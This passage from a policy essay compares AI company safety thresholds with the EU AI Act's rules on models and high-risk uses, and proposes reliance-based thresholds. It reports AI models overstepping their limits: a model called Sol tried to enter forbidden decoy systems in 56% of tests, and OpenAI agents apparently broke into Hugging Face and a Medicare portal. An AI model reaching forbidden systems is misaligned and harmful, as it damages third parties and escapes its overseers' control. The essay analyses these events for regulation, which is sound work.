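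That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also watches for misuse, so the true figure could be much lower. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

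OpenAI also tested how Astra behaved when given difficult tasks with forbidden decoy systems within reach. Astra kept to the tasks, while Sol tried to enter the decoys in 56% of comparable tests run without the usual safeguards. OpenAI reported these results itself, but it was at least testing for the kind of behaviour that led to the July attack on Hugging Face.

The Critical threshold could not have prevented that attack. Astra was the first model OpenAI designated Critical, so the models that broke into Hugging Face did not have that label. A lower threshold might have covered them, but it would have helped only if OpenAI had required better containment during testing for models that reached it.

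Companies also choose which abilities their policies cover. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyberattacks as an ability that needed further study. Version 3.0 of the policy omitted them, and Williams and Freund found no explanation. Six months later, OpenAI judged its model's cyber abilities to be Critical. A rule that applies to every company could at least require them all to test for the same dangers.

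### The EU's rules for models

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains such a rule. It gives extra duties to developers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, if those models pose "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced abilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's wide reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale.

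That definition would be hard to apply directly to a new model, so the Act also contains a numerical test. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The number of calculations is easy to check but is only a proxy for ability, so the Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and may consider how many people use them.

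Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories define measurable levels of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and decide in advance which levels are acceptable.

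Under the Code, developers may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic removed a similar pledge from its own policy. Each developer still defines "acceptable" for itself, but the Commission can question its judgement. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

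The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A signatory has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for a violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

These deadlines would have made little difference to Hugging Face, because OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly one day after linking its agents to it. They might have mattered for the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, which OpenAI's security team had recorded by 12 August. A five-day limit would have required a report by 17 August, 24 days before the company told Services Australia. But the report would have gone to the EU's AI Office, which would have had to pass it on. The Act's duties also apply mainly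 to models that companies place on the EU market, so it is uncertain how far they would cover a research model used only inside a company.

### The EU's rules for high-risk uses

A separate part of the AI Act sets duties based on what people use AI for. It lists high-risk uses, such as judging whether someone can repay a loan, choosing between job applicants, and deciding whether to grant, reduce or reclaim welfare benefits. The duties for these uses would apply to the bank's lending software even if it had no dangerous capabilities.

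The supplier must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, overrule its answers and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Banks that score borrowers, and public bodies in most of the listed areas, must also assess the effect on people's rights before they start using the system. Someone harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's part in it.

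These duties closely match the needs of the bank's customers, but the bank could still give a trained reviewer with full authority too many loans to check. The Act requires the organisation to make oversight possible, but not to measure whether the reviewer still catches mistakes, for example by planting errors. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's software, even though reclaiming benefits is on the list.

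The duties for the listed uses were to start in August 2026, on the same day as the Commission's powers over models, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

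| | Models with systemic risk | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | Advanced abilities, presumed from the amount of training | The purpose for which people use the system |
| Who must act | The model's developer | The system's supplier and the organisation that uses it |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report incidents | Manage risks, keep records and give people the means to overrule the system |
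| Start of duties | August 2025, with the Commission's powers from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Main enforcer | The Commission | National authorities |

### Whether the law favours sudden danger

Under this timetable, the EU regulates dangerous AI capabilities before it regulates institutions' reliance on AI. The Commission can already order a developer to withdraw a model that helps people make weapons, but a bank does not have to give its reviewers the authority to overrule its software until December 2027. If the reviewers leave before then, the bank may have nobody who can do the job.

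The best evidence against this reading is that the first part of the AI Act to take effect dealt largely with slower harms. Since February 2025, six months before the duties on general-purpose models began, the EU has banned several uses of AI. These include social scoring that treats people unfairly because of their past behaviour, and manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm. According to the Act's introductory text, such harm may accumulate over time.

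Older law also protects the bank's customers. Since 2018, the EU's data protection regulation has limited decisions made entirely by software when they significantly affect someone. If a contract or the person's consent allows such a decision, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A customer who is refused a loan therefore does not have to wait until 2027 for some right to challenge the refusal.

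The rules for models also address gradual harm. The Code's category of harmful manipulation covers efforts to change the beliefs of large populations, including through long conversations. Companies following the Code should also consider risks to public mental health and democratic processes, and risks from the concentration of power. The rules for high-risk uses are longer and more detailed than the rules for models. Lawmakers did not treat slow harm as an afterthought in the original timetable, under which the duties for high-risk uses would have started at the same time as the Commission's power to enforce the duties on models.

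The EU acts sooner against sudden danger in its rules on human oversight, mainly because of the postponement, but not in its rules on manipulation and social scoring. The claim that it also acts more fully against sudden danger is harder to defend. The Act gives individuals detailed protection from unfair decisions, whether the harm is fast or slow, but does much less about institutions that slowly lose the ability to work without AI. For example, a bank could explain every loan refusal and respect every customer's rights while its staff forgot how to assess a loan.

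Incident reports have the same limit. A breach of fundamental rights can count as a serious incident, but someone has to recognise a particular event as a breach. A single Robodebt letter might not have looked like a breach, and a reviewer who catches slightly fewer errors each year never produces an event to report.

### Thresholds based on reliance

A threshold can measure how an AI system is used rather than what it can do. Anthropic calls the triggers in version 3.0 of its policy "capability or usage" thresholds, and the sabotage threshold depends partly on how heavily people rely on AI systems and how much access those systems have. Anthropic wrote the sabotage threshold to prevent a later catastrophe, with AI companies as the first concern, but a regulator could apply the same idea to an ordinary institution that is becoming dependent on AI.

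For example, a regulator could require a tax office to plant 50 errors a year among its AI system's recommendations. If staff caught fewer than 35, the office would have to return some decisions to people until the number recovered. Like Anthropic's thresholds, this rule would require a response based on a test of ability, but it would test the staff's ability to catch errors rather than the AI system's capabilities.

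A threshold for organisations that use models would be harder to apply than one for the models themselves. A few companies train the most advanced models, while thousands of organisations use them, so bodies like the sector monitors in Kasirzadeh's tiered framework would have to apply it. Staff might learn to recognise planted errors, and a manager might train them only for the test. Nobody yet knows whether 35 is the right number, or whether any single number would suit both a tax office and a hospital. Anthropic had the same difficulty deciding when a model had become dangerous, but found that a fixed target still made it build better safeguards.
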